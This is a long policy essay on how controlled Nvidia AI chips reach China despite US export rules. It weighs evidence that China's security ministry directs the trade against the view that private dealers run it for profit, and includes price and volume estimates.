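# Workarounds to chip export controls: Chinese state strategy or private profit?

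## The chip controls and the ways around them

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to restrict the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China. These rules require a government licence before certain goods may go to certain countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Chips have reached China anyway. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Chinese companies have also used restricted chips by renting time on machines abroad.

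People who agree on most of these facts disagree about who is responsible for the trade. Some think the Chinese state directs it as part of a long-term plan. Others think private dealers run it for profit. A third view is that the state doesn't run the trade but uses it and helps it along.

### The chips and the companies that sell them

An AI chip is a processor that does a huge number of simple multiplications and additions at once. An AI model consists largely of big tables of numbers, and both training it (adjusting those numbers using data) and running it consist mainly of multiplying such tables together. An ordinary processor can do this too, but far too slowly. Developers of the largest models link thousands of AI chips into one system, so fast memory and fast connections between chips matter nearly as much as arithmetic speed.

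Nvidia, a Californian company, designed most of the chips at issue. The H100 and H200 belong to its Hopper generation. The H20 is a weaker Hopper chip that Nvidia designed for China to stay within earlier US limits. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, cites an estimate that the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20. The B200 belongs to the newer and stronger Blackwell generation.

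Washington restricts the chips because it wants to stay ahead of China in AI, and computing power is one of the few inputs to AI that customs officers can block. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the aim as limiting Chinese companies' access to the computing power behind the most capable models, for military and civilian purposes. But Tang and Tran point out that Washington has never made clear whether it wants to cap Chinese capability, slow its growth, or merely shape the conditions under which it develops.

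TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, makes Nvidia's chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how they are then sold. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy complete servers containing the chips from companies such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE. The rest of the trade goes through distributors, only a few of which are large (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics). Distributors seldom deal with the final customer and instead supply resellers, which are smaller firms all over the world. The end user, the organisation that finally uses the chips, can therefore be three or four sales away from Nvidia.

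Each of those sales weakens the seller's legal responsibility. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does with the goods unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. BIS interprets "knowledge" fairly broadly. A company that sees warning signs must ask questions, and it may not avoid knowledge by ignoring them. Foreign resellers are also liable under US law, but US officials generally need a foreign government's cooperation to inspect a foreign firm's records or warehouse, and the Justice Department needs an extradition before it can try someone who stays abroad.

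### The rules since 2022

The first general rule came on 7 October 2022, weeks after the government sent Nvidia and its American rival AMD notices limiting particular exports. The rule covered advanced chips, computers that contain them, and goods for Chinese supercomputers and chip factories, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022), a law firm's summary from that week. BIS also extended the controls to certain products that foreign factories make with US technology, so a chip from a Taiwanese plant can fall under American law.

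A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the controls. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the chips go to a subsidiary elsewhere. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a companion rule covered more kinds of chipmaking equipment and extended the equipment controls to 21 more countries under US arms embargoes. The 2022 and 2023 rules are still the foundation of the system.

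For about a year, though, many companies were unsure how much of the subsidiary requirement still applied. The Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce it. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Chinese AI companies may have used this uncertainty to buy Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance stating that the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule and had applied all along (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Under that interpretation, any such unlicensed purchases broke the law, even if the buyers believed they were legal.

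On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that even the H20 now needed a licence, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion on stock and orders it could no longer use (NVIDIA, 2025). Washington began to grant licences in July. In August it announced that Nvidia and AMD would hand over 15 per cent of the proceeds, but Fortune (2025) reported at the end of that month that no regulation required this and that Nvidia had booked no H20 revenue from China in the quarter. Beijing then restricted H20 imports. Since January 2026, US policy has allowed easier review of chips below the H200's level, but only if they are on commercial sale in the United States. It is unclear whether the H20, which was designed for the Chinese market, qualifies.

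In December 2025 President Trump decided to allow sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. BIS now judges each application on its merits, subject to conditions, instead of presuming that it will refuse. Shipments to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received, a US laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. The chips are also subject to a 25 per cent tariff as they pass through the United States. The presumption of refusal still applies to Chinese companies' sites in other countries.

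Although that policy formally stands, AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries a Reuters account, reports that the sales have stopped. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November Nvidia told investors that it was no longer shipping them, but gave no reason. One plausible reason is that Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, which had left around 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong.

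The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and concerns data centres outside China. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips that they know will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, a small number for a modern data centre. Operators who already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also now need licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned. BIS has also formally withdrawn most of the Diffusion Rule.

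This rule is in force but could still change, since BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Congress may also supersede it. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House had put three export control bills into its final version of the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. None of the three was law by then.

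### Four workarounds

From here on, "workaround" means any way, legal or illegal, to get or use controlled chips despite the controls. Most of the workarounds that investigators and reporters have described fall into four categories.

**Resellers and front companies.** A front company buys in its own name to hide the real buyer. It orders chips or servers from a reseller, usually in a country where the sale looks ordinary, and sends them on to China. Moving goods through a third country like this is called transshipment. The end user may arrange the purchase through a shell company, or a broker may buy first and find a customer later. Anyone who knowingly sends controlled chips to China without a licence breaks US law, wherever they live. Epoch AI notes that selling these chips inside China is not illegal under Chinese law.

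**Servers for a data centre abroad.** The declared buyer appears to be an operator that will use the servers outside China, but the servers are then sent on. Sending goods to a buyer or country other than the declared one is called diversion, and it is illegal when the goods are controlled chips bound for China without a licence. In the largest criminal case, US prosecutors in 2026 charged three men with ties to Super Micro, one of them an executive, over $2.5 billion of servers sold to an intermediary. The prosecutors allege that the intermediary sent most of the servers to China. Avellar and Grunewald recount a further allegation that the scheme included setting up non-working replicas for inspectors to count. If the prosecutors are right, people inside the seller helped organise the diversion. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is also suspected of diversion but denies wrongdoing.

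**Renting computing power outside China.** A Chinese developer can pay for time on chips in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and send its work there over the internet, so no chip enters China. For years this was generally lawful. BIS said in a January 2009 opinion, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Separate restrictions on military uses and on listed organisations still applied. By early 2026 Tang and Tran were calling the cloud a "path of least resistance" for buyers who could not import chips.

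The November rule restricts some of this renting by requiring a licence to supply the chips, but renting below the threshold remains possible. BIS also used the rule to make claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims "contestable". Most past renting can therefore reasonably be treated as legal when it happened, though the US government may argue otherwise in particular cases. Renting from a foreign owner differs from buying chips for one's own foreign subsidiary, which has required a licence since 2023.

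A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips may design its own, but it then needs a factory to make them. It can order from a foreign manufacturer through another firm, which is how TSMC-made silicon got into processors of Huawei, the Chinese technology group. Or it can buy chipmaking machines through a company that conceals where they will end up. Both are illegal if the true customer needed a licence and nobody obtained one. Huawei needed one because it has been on the Entity List since 2019. This BIS list names foreign organisations that may receive controlled US goods only with a licence. Many purchases of chipmaking machines before October 2022 were lawful, and Chinese factories still use some of that equipment.

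The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) responded to the manufacturing route by requiring a factory to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless it can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule leaves factories fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the chip's designer is not on an approved list.

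A company short of computing power can partly substitute one of these routes for another. Tang and Tran expect that tighter limits on renting would push some Chinese firms back towards hardware, and so towards smuggling, while plentiful legal H200s would reduce their need for the cloud. A rule change in Washington may therefore increase smuggling without any decision in Beijing.

### From state direction to private profit

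The competing explanations of the trade can be placed on a scale of state involvement. At one end, under **state direction**, a state body sets the goal, gives tasks to those who carry them out, and can stop them. For example, a ministry would be directing the trade if it told a broker which servers to obtain and could call off the purchase. At the other end, under **commercial evasion**, private parties start and run the trade for profit, without state tasks or help. In between, under **state encouragement**, state bodies help, buy from or knowingly tolerate a trade that others start and run. For example, a public laboratory that knowingly buys smuggled servers from a dealer is encouraging the trade, even if it never told the dealer how to get them.

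Between the two ends of the scale, state involvement can range from officials tolerating a workaround to officials funding it, and evidence of the weaker kind is easily mistaken for evidence of the stronger. A government can want more computing power in the country, and say so in every plan it publishes, without having sent anyone to smuggle chips. The four workarounds may also sit at different points on the scale. A start-up that rents lawful capacity in Malaysia needs no help from the state, but one might expect the state to take an interest in getting advanced chips made for a company as important to Beijing as Huawei.

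The remedies depend on whether the trade is Chinese state strategy or private profit-seeking. If Beijing directs it, Beijing can end it, and the US government can press leaders there to do so or threaten penalties that outweigh the gain. It has had opportunities. Trump was leaving for what he expected to be his third meeting of the year with President Xi Jinping when the Associated Press reported the November rule (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Arresting brokers would achieve less if Beijing were directing the trade, because it could recruit others.

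If the trade is a dispersed market, a promise from Xi would change little unless Chinese police then went after the dealers. The United States would have to do most of the enforcement itself, dealer by dealer, by checking buyers, inspecting data centres and prosecuting the people it can reach. This is slow, and BIS is poorly equipped for it. The administration has requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald judge that even this would not fully close its resource gap. Washington could also influence the trade through prices, because dealers respond to them. Epoch AI observes that grey-market demand seemed to fall when the United States lifted its H20 restrictions in July 2025.

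If the Chinese state encourages the workarounds, the response would call for both pressure on Beijing and policing of dealers. Washington could press Beijing to tell public bodies to stop buying smuggled chips, or to make reselling them a crime. Private customers would still want the chips, so the dealers who supply them would still need policing.

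## The view that the Chinese state directs the workarounds

The most specific allegation of state direction comes from serving and former intelligence officials from Asia, the United States and Europe. In November 2026, they told the New York Times that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence and security agency, had been helping Chinese companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips. They described a dedicated team and a campaign that had been running for at least two years.

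Others who describe a Chinese strategy mostly infer it. The Cipher Brief, a US national security publication, described a $160 million smuggling operation run by a Houston businessman, who has pleaded guilty, and concluded that it "reveals a broader strategy: if you can't build it, take it". Its account of the case cites false shipping records, shell transactions and more than $50 million wired from China, but mentions no ministry.

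JP Castellanos, director of threat intelligence at the security firm Binary Defense, told the publication that China works on self-reliance at home while acquiring foreign technology by other means, including smuggling. Christopher Wray, a former FBI director, spoke of a Chinese strategy "to lie, to cheat and to steal", but he was talking about hackers and insiders who take source code and chip designs. State involvement in such theft would not prove that the state also directs the buying of finished servers through resellers.

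Some writers say "China" when they mean Chinese companies. In *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, the institute's analyst Jack Burnham uses the Super Micro charges to illustrate China's efforts to get around the controls. But he goes on to describe intense demand from Chinese firms and loopholes in American law, and he doesn't allege that Beijing ordered anything. He recommends tighter US rules and more resources for BIS.

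The US research group C4ADS (2026) found that most of the universities and institutes it traced buying restricted Nvidia chips had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. These ties don't establish that the state directed the workarounds, because the buyers may still have gone to ordinary dealers.

### From a national goal to a task for the security ministry

The argument for state direction has three premises. China's leaders have made technological self-reliance a national goal. A Communist Party commission coordinates the work towards it. The Ministry of State Security (MSS) has taken on the task of overcoming foreign technology restrictions. The conclusion is that getting chips abroad is state policy, and that the people who do it are carrying out that policy.

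Nobody seriously disputes that the Chinese state wants technological self-reliance. President Xi Jinping said in a March 2013 speech, quoted by Nikkei Asia (2026), that a country could protect its economy and its defence only by mastering core technology itself. Chinese authorities renewed their pledge of self-reliance in AI in spring 2026, when a top official said that Beijing must "withstand any containment or suppression", according to Semafor's *China doubles down on pledge for AI self-reliance* (2026). China had just blocked the American company Meta from buying Manus, an AI start-up.

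Smuggled Nvidia chips less obviously serve this goal. In April 2016 Xi told a meeting on cybersecurity that money cannot buy core technology and that China must develop its own. (The remark appears in *理论学习参考* (2026), a study bulletin from the party propaganda department of Huazhong University of Science and Technology.) A company that depends on smuggled American hardware is hardly self-reliant, and Beijing has itself limited imports of Nvidia chips.

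Castellanos's account of two tracks could reconcile these facts. Chinese developers need computing power now, and domestic factories can't yet supply enough of it, so a government could want foreign chips as a stopgap while it builds an industry to replace them. That is a sensible policy for Beijing, but so is leaving the stopgap to private dealers, who were going to sell the chips anyway. The state's interest in the chips therefore doesn't show who obtained them.

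The coordinating body is the Central Science and Technology Commission, which Xi created in 2023. It belongs to the party and ranks above the government ministries, according to *NYT*, the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's account of the New York Times report. Its head, Ding Xuexiang, sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the party. *China's Spy Agency Ran a Secret Two-Year Campaign* (Faisal, 2026), another account of the newspaper's report, describes the commission's job as speeding up self-reliance and mobilising research institutions, scientists and companies for that purpose. On a tour of energy and computing facilities in May 2026, Ding called computing power an important measure of national strength, according to *紐時：中國國安部秘密推動AI晶片「反封鎖」行動至少2年* (陳, 2026), a Taiwanese news report that cites the state news agency Xinhua.

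A commission of that rank could give the security ministry a part in a national plan, and the New York Times describes the ministry's campaign as part of the wider effort the commission coordinates. But the commission's budget and plans are secret, as Anadolu Ajansı notes, and no public document shows that Ding or his colleagues discussed smuggled chips or set a target for them. Most of the commission's known work concerns laboratories and companies inside China, so it would have plenty to do even if private dealers supplied every smuggled server.

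Supporters of the direction view can also cite history. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), by the US technology policy think tank ITIF, traces state efforts to acquire overseas expertise back to 1950, when the Chinese government set up a committee to arrange the return of scientists from the United States. In 2006 the government launched Project 111 to recruit 1,000 foreign experts from the world's top 100 universities and research institutes. The Thousand Talents Program followed in 2008, and ITIF considers economic espionage a significant part of it.

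These programmes make it easier to believe that Beijing would organise an effort to acquire chips, but they are a weak precedent for state direction in the strict sense. Under the Thousand Talents Program, the state offered rewards to scientists who brought their research to China, and the scientists decided whether to accept. If the chip trade worked the same way, the state would sponsor it and buy from it, but dealers would choose their own deals, which is closer to state encouragement.

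### Chen Yixin's article

The third step, about the ministry's task, rests partly on a long essay by the minister, Chen Yixin, who has led the MSS since late 2022. Chen published it in April 2026 in *Qiushi*, the party's theoretical journal, and its opening sections are available in English as *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* (Chen 2026). Faisal describes the essay as the moment when Chen "unveiled the expanded mission" of overcoming Western technology barriers.

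The essay is about how to combine economic development with national security. Chen lists six "struggles" China must wage, against subversion, hegemonism, separatism, terrorism, espionage and blockades. "Blockade" here means foreign restrictions on what China can obtain, so the US chip controls fall under it. He also writes that technological competition between the great powers has reached its most critical period, one of "close-quarters combat".

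In a passage on blockades, which the Huazhong University bulletin reprints in Chinese, Chen calls for deepening the counter-blockade struggle to secure self-reliance. Chen says China should advance AI research, the AI industry and the use of AI. It should concentrate on the key technologies where foreigners have it in a chokehold (the Chinese phrase is literally "neck-choking"), and put more effort into original innovation. It should solve the problem of things it cannot get by asking, buying or begging. It should also assess the risks of frontier technology, give special protection to the country's most important technical assets, and guard against foreign theft of its resources and core technology.

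Taken literally, the sentence covers domestic innovation and the protection of Chinese technology. It doesn't mention acquiring anything abroad, openly or covertly. The phrase about asking, buying and begging most naturally means that China must invent what others refuse to supply, because it comes straight after the call for original innovation and echoes Xi's 2016 remark that money cannot buy core technology. That phrase is the only part that might suggest acquisition abroad, since smuggling is another way to get chips that nobody will sell.

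A supporter of the view that the state directs the workarounds could argue that the MSS has spies and doesn't design processors, so if its minister lists AI progress among the struggles, one way his ministry could contribute is by obtaining foreign chips.

However, Chen's list extends beyond his own ministry. The same passage calls for more dialogue between the great powers and for unification with Taiwan, which are tasks for the whole Chinese state. At the end of the essay, Chen sets out eight programmes of work specifically for the state security agencies. The technology programme would equip the agencies themselves with AI and other advanced tools, and the foreign work programme concerns protecting China's interests and investments overseas. Neither mentions obtaining technology for Chinese companies.

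The essay shows that the head of the MSS publicly treats foreign technology restrictions as a matter of national security. It does not mention buying, but a minister running a covert buying campaign would not describe it in a party journal. The essay would probably read much the same whether or not the campaign existed, so the omission is very weak evidence against the officials' account, and the essay is not evidence for it either.

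Alex Joske, who researches Chinese intelligence for the consultancy Garnaut Global, goes somewhat further. He told the New York Times that Chen was signalling to the party leadership and his own agency that the ministry had made AI competition with the United States a top long-term priority. That seems a fair reading of the essay's emphasis, but such a priority could mean better intelligence on foreign chipmakers or better protection for Chinese ones, rather than directing the workarounds.

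The dates also suggest that the essay was not the start of a campaign. If the officials are right, the ministry's team was at work by late 2024, well over a year before the essay appeared. Chen had also already called for more technological self-reliance and better mechanisms against sanctions in *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, an earlier article looking back on ten years of Xi's security doctrine.

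### The working group inside the ministry

The last step therefore depends on the officials' account, which The New York Times published on 21 November 2026 in an article by Chris Buckley and Julian E. Barnes. According to Nagaland Post's *China's spy agency made AI chips priority* (2026), which carries a summary by the Indian news agency PTI, the ministry has made it a priority to acquire advanced chips and gather intelligence on the chip industry. Chen set up a working group to lead this campaign, which has been running for at least two years.

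The group helps Chinese companies acquire advanced chips and smuggle them into the country, and it collects intelligence on the semiconductor industry and its supply chains. Faisal adds that the group was assigned to support "counter-blockade" work, the same term that Chen used in *Qiushi*. According to Faisal, several foreign officials told the newspaper that the group reports directly to Chen.

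The newspaper linked the campaign to allegations of espionage. US officials allege that the ministry worked with Alice Huang, the founder of the cloud company Megaspeed, to spy on Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. China has called the allegations about Alice Huang "pure fabrication". The ministry did not answer the newspaper's questions about the chip campaign, so Beijing has neither confirmed nor denied the working group. This reveals little, since a security ministry has reasons not to discuss its operations whether the claims about them are true or false.

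How much weight the account deserves depends on what the officials could have known. Intelligence services intercept communications and recruit informants, which works well for learning that a team exists, who leads it and what its orders are, but less well for measuring a market. An official could learn whom the group reports to from one good source inside the ministry, but would need to follow a great many shipments to know what share of the chip smuggling the group had assisted. It therefore makes sense that the account's most precise claims are about the group's organisation.

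The officials come from three continents, which makes it less likely that one government invented the story. But they may not be independent, because allied services share intelligence and several officials could be repeating the same report. Some work for governments with a stake in the story, which appeared two days after Washington's new rule on overseas data centres took effect. Evidence of a Chinese state campaign helps the case for such rules. None of this makes the account false, and serving officials are the people most likely to know whether it is true.

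The intelligence behind the claims remains secret. Published accounts of the newspaper's report do not identify any shipment the group arranged or any company that received chips through it, and they do not give the size of its staff or budget.

*中共國安部追AI晶片 美查走私鏈* (范, 2026), published on a Taiwanese news site, points out that the Justice Department's public indictments and press releases neither name China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) as a defendant nor state that it directed the deals. This is weaker evidence against state direction than it may seem, because prosecutors can convict a smuggler without proving who in Beijing wanted the goods, and they have reason to keep secret intelligence out of a trial. Still, if the ministry were behind a large part of the trade, some trace of it would probably turn up eventually in seized phones, payment records or the testimony of defendants who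 plead guilty.

Even if every claim in the account is true, it doesn't show that the state directs the trade. Chen evidently set a goal and gave tasks to his own staff, but their reported job is to help companies acquire and smuggle chips, and help by itself is only state encouragement. For example, an officer might warn a Chinese cloud company that US investigators are watching its supplier, which helps with smuggling but leaves the company free to buy or not. If the officer instead told a broker which servers to get, for whom, and when to stop, the state would be directing that deal. "Help companies acquire and smuggle" could describe either case, and the public account doesn't establish which happened, or how often.

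Joske said that the MSS uses business covers and is comfortable running people as assets without telling them whom they work for. A broker could therefore take orders from what looks like an ordinary customer, make an ordinary profit, and never learn that the customer was an MSS front. Evidence that a smuggler acted for money and believed he was serving a private client would not rule out state direction.

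This point favours the direction view, but if profit-seeking brokers who know nothing of the ministry are compatible with state direction, then finding such brokers can't support that view either. The claim can be tested only further up the chain, where someone pays for the goods and decides where they go. A front for the ministry would need funding and would have to deliver the servers to someone, and investigators can sometimes trace both the money and the servers.

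### The duty to assist intelligence work

Some versions of the argument don't depend on a working group, because Chinese law already entitles the state to its citizens' help. The Cipher Brief counts "legal compulsion over Chinese nationals" among the advantages of Chinese intelligence services. This argument usually rests on the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 allows the intelligence agencies to demand such help.

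A supporter can argue from this law that no Chinese broker or cloud company is ever fully private, because the ministry may approach any of them, and they would find it hard to refuse and would have to keep quiet about it. The law is therefore good evidence that the MSS could direct people and companies within its reach.

But a legal duty to help the state when asked doesn't show that the state asked. A country with conscription can call up any man of the right age, but that doesn't show that a particular man is a soldier. The law applies equally to Chinese companies that smuggle servers and those that don't, so it can't help distinguish a state operation from a private one.

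The law also fits one of the working group's reported jobs better than the other, because the duty it imposes concerns *intelligence work*. That term clearly covers a Chinese manager at a data centre in Singapore reporting what he has heard about Nvidia's deliveries. Buying a rack of servers and shipping it to Shenzhen is procurement, which counts as intelligence work only under a generous interpretation. The MSS may well be able to insist on that interpretation, since few companies would want to dispute it with the ministry.

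Article 7 also places no duty on resellers in Malaysia or the United States who are not Chinese citizens, so the ministry would have to pay or deceive them, directly or through someone else. Paying them is easy when the trade is profitable. The profits also give the Chinese participants their own reason to take part, so the ministry has less need to compel them.

### The missing share of the trade

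If the working group exists as the officials describe it, the largest gap in the case is that its share of the trade is unknown. As an illustration, if the group had helped to bring in 30,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, that would be a serious intelligence operation, but only about 10 per cent of the trade on Epoch AI's low estimate and about 2 per cent on its high one. The public evidence is compatible with much lower or much higher figures.

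It is also unclear whether the group started smuggling networks or joined existing ones. It could have formed at any time between late 2022, when Chen became minister shortly after the first chip controls, and about November 2024, the latest start consistent with "at least two years". If it formed in the first months of Chen's tenure, its officers could have helped to build some of the early routes. C4ADS traced diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia from 2023 onwards, so if the group formed in 2024, its officers would have found dealers who already had suppliers, shell companies and customers. They might have needed only to introduce those dealers to another buyer.

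## The view that profit drives the trade

Restricted Nvidia chips sell for more inside China than outside it, and whoever gets them across the border keeps the difference. On the commercial view, this price gap is enough to explain the trade. The controls make the chips scarce in China, which raises their price and attracts dealers. These dealers can operate without instructions from the government or even knowledge of one another.

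Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by a US hardware-review outlet that interviewed middlemen across Asia, states this view most bluntly, calling the trade in China "just a market". Leland Miller, who sits on a commission that advises Congress on China, also stressed demand. After the Super Micro charges, he said such schemes would not happen without "an enormous desperation within the Chinese tech industry" (quoted in Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand*).

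Grunewald and Fist (2025) give the fullest account of the incentives in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They argue that smuggling is profitable because American chips are faster, more plentiful and easier to program than Chinese ones, and because BIS has too few people to stop it. Of 22 notable AI models developed exclusively in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips. The evidence in these sources suggests that the trade could exist without the Chinese state, though none of them was written to prove that the state is absent.

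It is also easy to become a dealer. Grunewald and Fist note that a shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up. Epoch AI reports that in August 2024 the New York Times found nearly 100 stores in China claiming to sell restricted chips. Epoch AI's own list of alleged smugglers includes a college student with six chips and a broker with 4,800. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that one Shenzhen vendor says he also sells Nvidia chips to Russians and Iranians. A state trying to relieve its own chip shortage would have little reason to allow those sales.

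### What a smuggled server earns

The price of Nvidia's B300 server, which holds eight Blackwell chips, shows how much money is involved. In April 2026 the server cost about $550,000 in the United States and about 7 million yuan, or $1 million, in China, according to a Reuters report based on four industry sources (*Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, The Standard). That leaves about $450,000 for the smugglers' costs and profit.

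For the costs, the best available guide is Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank. They estimated that a network of shell companies buying in small lots would spend about $4,700 per chip on staff, offices, legal fees and shipping. Freight is a tiny part of this, at well under a dollar per chip in their central estimate. They also assumed that smugglers would lose about 2 per cent of chips to inspectors, damage or theft. Applied to one B300 server, the sums look like this:

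| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Resale price in China | $1,000,000 |
| Purchase price in the United States | −$550,000 |
| Staff, shell companies and shipping (8 × $4,700) | −$38,000 |
| Allowance for lost goods (2 per cent of the purchase price) | −$11,000 |
| Left for the intermediaries | about $400,000 |

The reseller abroad, the broker and the dealer in China would together earn about 73 per cent on the purchase price, but there are no good figures on how they split it. The calculation leaves out the cost of tying up half a million dollars for weeks and the pay people would require to risk prison.

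The cost estimate is very rough. Grunewald and Aird based it mostly on intuition, and their range runs from $93 to $410,000 per chip. The top figure assumes an expensive network that moves very few chips. Smuggling one server would then cost over $3 million, and nobody would do it. But they thought that using a cloud company as a front and buying in bulk might add only $580 per chip, or less than $5,000 per server.

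Grunewald and Aird expected a smuggling operation run by the Chinese state to charge only enough to break even, and independent dealers to make a large profit. On the figures above, a break-even seller would have asked about $600,000 for the server, not $1 million. The April price therefore suggests that private dealers run the trade, at least at the point of sale. It doesn't rule out a state operation that delivers chips directly to chosen users, because those chips would never reach the open market. A front for the MSS might also charge the going rate to avoid standing out.

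Reporters have found both lower and higher markups than April's, which was about 80 per cent. The Japan Times (2023) quoted vendors in Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei electronics market on the price of single A100s, the generation before the H100. Notebookcheck's *Billion-dollar Nvidia B200 shipments bypass US export curbs to China* reports figures from a Financial Times investigation in July 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reports figures from a later one. The most recent prices come from a Washington Post visit to Shenzhen, summarised in Shalev's *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen* (2026).

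| Date | Product | US or usual price | Price in China | Multiple | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | A100 chip | $10,000 | $20,000 | 2 | The Japan Times |
| Mid-2025 | B200 racks | not given | not given | 1.5 | Notebookcheck |
| Late 2025 | B300 server | $500,000 | 4m yuan (about $570,000) | 1.1 | The Standard |
| April 2026 | B300 server | $550,000 | 7m yuan ($1m) | 1.8 | The Standard |
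| June 2026 | DGX B300 system | nearly $400,000 | over 8m yuan ($1.1m) | 2.8 | Tom's Hardware |
| November 2026 | B300 server | $500,000–600,000 | $3m–3.4m | 5 to 7 | Shalev |

These rows mix different products, and most of the Chinese prices are asking prices, not sale prices. Reports on 2024, which the table leaves out, disagree. Grunewald and Fist concluded from press investigations that smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States, while Epoch AI says that resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times what server makers charge. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* cites a Financial Times finding that customers in China paid less than Americans to rent high-end Nvidia chips.

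The rise since late 2025 is much clearer. Reuters's sources attributed it to a crackdown on smuggling, especially the Super Micro prosecution in March, and to strong demand from Chinese technology companies. Morgan Stanley estimated that Chinese AI models' share of worldwide usage grew from 5 to 32 per cent in the year to March 2026.

Dealers probably earn less than the November prices suggest. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that resellers in Shenzhen said the B300 was out of stock and buyers had to settle for older chips. In April the highest rent for a B300 server in China was 190,000 yuan a month. At that rent, a $3 million server would take about nine years to pay for itself, before electricity costs, so few rental companies would buy one unless rents had risen steeply since. Dealers can't profit from high prices if they have no stock,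 so the trade as a whole may be making less money than it did when margins were thinner.

### Estimating the size of the trade

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers extrapolate from the cases that reporters and prosecutors have found. Grunewald and Fist did this for 2024 with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to produce a range of possible totals.

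Grunewald and Fist's simulation has two pathways. In one, shell companies outside China buy small lots from resellers, and vendors in China sell them on. They calculated the total for this pathway by multiplying the number of vendors by the average sales of each. The Wall Street Journal had counted about 70 vendors, so they used a range of 38 to 150, and they assumed that each sold an average of between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. For example, 75 vendors selling 130 chips a month would move 117,000 chips in a year.

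In the other pathway, real cloud companies act as fronts for larger purchases. Grunewald and Fist assumed one to ten fronts, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 per cent of them. They gave a 75 per cent chance that only the small-lot pathway was in use, a 20 per cent chance that both were, and a 5 per cent chance that the whole framework was wrong.

The resulting median was about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

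Epoch AI's range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 has a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Epoch AI blended two separate estimates. One starts outside China, with allegations of diverted or missing chips, and has a median of about 530,000. The other starts with vendors inside China, much as Grunewald and Fist did, and has a median of about 700,000.

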